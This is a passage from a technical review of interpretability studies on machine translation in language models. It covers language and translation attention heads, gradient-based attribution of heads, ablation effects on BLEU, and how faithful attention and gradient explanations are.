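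Following Kobayashi and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the attention weights by the value vectors before interpreting the heads. Some heads drew mainly on the source word, others on the language names and punctuation that mark the task, and others on neighbouring tokens. In a small test of whether the model goes through English when translating between other languages, they traced the word "book" from German and Russian into Chinese. The feed-forward networks' output in layers 16 to 26 was most similar to the English word.

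Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, moved from words to whole sentences. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 20 directions, between English and ten other languages. Their prompts contained five example translations and no instruction, so the model had to infer the task from the examples. They spoiled the examples in two ways:

- They put the example translations into a mixture of languages, which removed the information about the output language. Heads that restored the right prediction in this case are "language heads".
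- They replaced the example translations with unrelated sentences in the right language, which removed the sign that the output should mean the same as the source. Heads that restored the prediction here are "translation heads".

In each case only 5 to 10 heads stood out, fewer than 1% of those in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The two groups were mostly separate. Of the heads in the top 5% for either group, only 13% were in the top 5% for both.

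Lasnier and colleagues then gave Gemma a sentence without an instruction or examples. While the model wrote, they added the average outputs of the top 1% of language heads and the top 1% of translation heads. The translations were about as good as with an explicit instruction, but adding the outputs of only one group worked poorly. Setting 1% of the language heads to zero made the model mix languages when it translated out of English. When it translated into English, it kept writing English, probably because English is its default.

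These translation heads seem to carry the request to translate rather than the meaning of a particular sentence. Their outputs were averaged over many sentences, and averages from one language pair usually worked for another. Wolof, which the models handle badly, was an exception.

This may explain why different studies find different heads. In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that connect each output token with its source token. They found a small number in every model they studied, largely the same ones for different language pairs. Removing them sharply reduced translation quality, while removing other heads at random had little effect. Lasnier and colleagues looked for these heads among their own results for a small Qwen model but didn't find them. They attribute this to the different aims of the two studies. Lasnier's intact and spoiled prompts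 ended with the same source sentence, so a head that only looks up source words would have had little to restore. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues replaced the name of the language, and four of the five most important heads in their study were language heads, as one would expect.

Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, changed the source sentence itself. They kept a correct translation r fixed and measured how much more probable it was after its own source than after an unrelated sentence:

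M = log P(r | right source) − log P(r | wrong source)

Patching every head separately would have taken too many runs, so they estimated each head's effect with a gradient:

effect of a head ≈ gradient of M with respect to its output × (output with right source − output with wrong source)

This works like gradient times embedding, except that it multiplies the gradient by the difference between two states the model actually computed, instead of the difference between an embedding and zero. One backward pass covers all the heads, but the result is still a linear approximation.

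Brinton and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, each with 8 billion parameters, on all 56 directions between eight languages. In Llama, the ten strongest heads had effects 5.2 times as large as in a control where neither source matched the translation. Some heads ranked among the top 20 in all 56 directions. To test the estimates directly, the researchers replaced the outputs of the top ten heads with their averages, and BLEU fell for all eight target languages. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers lowered BLEU about half as much, which suggests that many other heads in those layers also matter for translation.

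The same change weakened the models' preference for the right answer in multiple-choice questions that involved no translation. Brinton and colleagues take this as evidence that the models translate mostly with general language abilities, not with a separate mechanism for each language pair. A training experiment supports this view. Further training on 100 million tokens, mostly Xhosa text without translations, raised Llama's Xhosa-to-English score from 16.8 to 24.8 BLEU. Training on translated sentence pairs instead raised it to 24.9. Without sentence pairs, a smaller Aya model achieved only 73% of the gain it made with them, and the researchers accept that mechanisms specific to translation probably exist as well.

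### Earlier findings tested on language models

The doubts about attention weights carry over to language models. In the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM, Maka and colleagues found a head that attended strongly to the English pronoun's position just before the model wrote the German one. When they varied this attention weight from 0.01 to 0.99, the model chose the right pronoun about equally often. They suspect that other heads perform the same function, so the model doesn't need this one. An analyst who saw only the attention heatmap would have concluded that this head links the two pronouns.

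Forcing other heads to attend to a useful word did improve the model's choice of pronoun, and Maka and colleagues trained the model to attend to such words without being forced. For one head, training raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, almost as much as forced attention did (2.8). For another, training raised it by only 1.0 point, compared with 3.6 for forced attention.

Experiments by Maka and colleagues also show why word labels are less clear in a decoder-only model. Each source word is linked to both the position where the model reads it and the one before, where the model was predicting it. The researchers tested both positions, and some heads helped when they attended to either.

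The evidence on gradients is narrower. In language models, explaining why the model prefers one candidate word to another, as Yin and Neubig proposed, works far better than explaining one candidate alone. But Maka and colleagues used gradients to rank attention heads, not input words, and so did Brinton and colleagues. Their results therefore don't show whether a plain gradient links words as poorly in language models as it did in Ding and colleagues' translation Transformer, or whether SmoothGrad would fix those links. AlignAtt4LLM's heads were chosen using word links from another language model, so their accuracy isn't comparable with an AER based on human links.

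*Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024) measured how much different parts of the prompt contribute when a model translates with earlier sentences as context. It used deletion and ALTI-Logit, a relative of ALTI+ that explains the score of the output word. Of the five models, the two best translators had the smallest share of the contribution coming from the earlier word that a pronoun refers to. The differences between models were small and showed no clear pattern, whereas a study of encoder-decoder models had found larger ones. A higher share for the right context word therefore doesn't reliably indicate a better translator.

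Using proxy models, Jierui Li and colleagues ranked deletion ahead of gradients and attention, but they tested only recurrent models and encoder-decoder Transformers, so applying their ranking to a decoder-only model is an extrapolation. The deletion test has a practical advantage here because it needs only the probabilities of output words. The logit lens, patching and gradients need access to the model's internals, which is why these studies used models with published weights.
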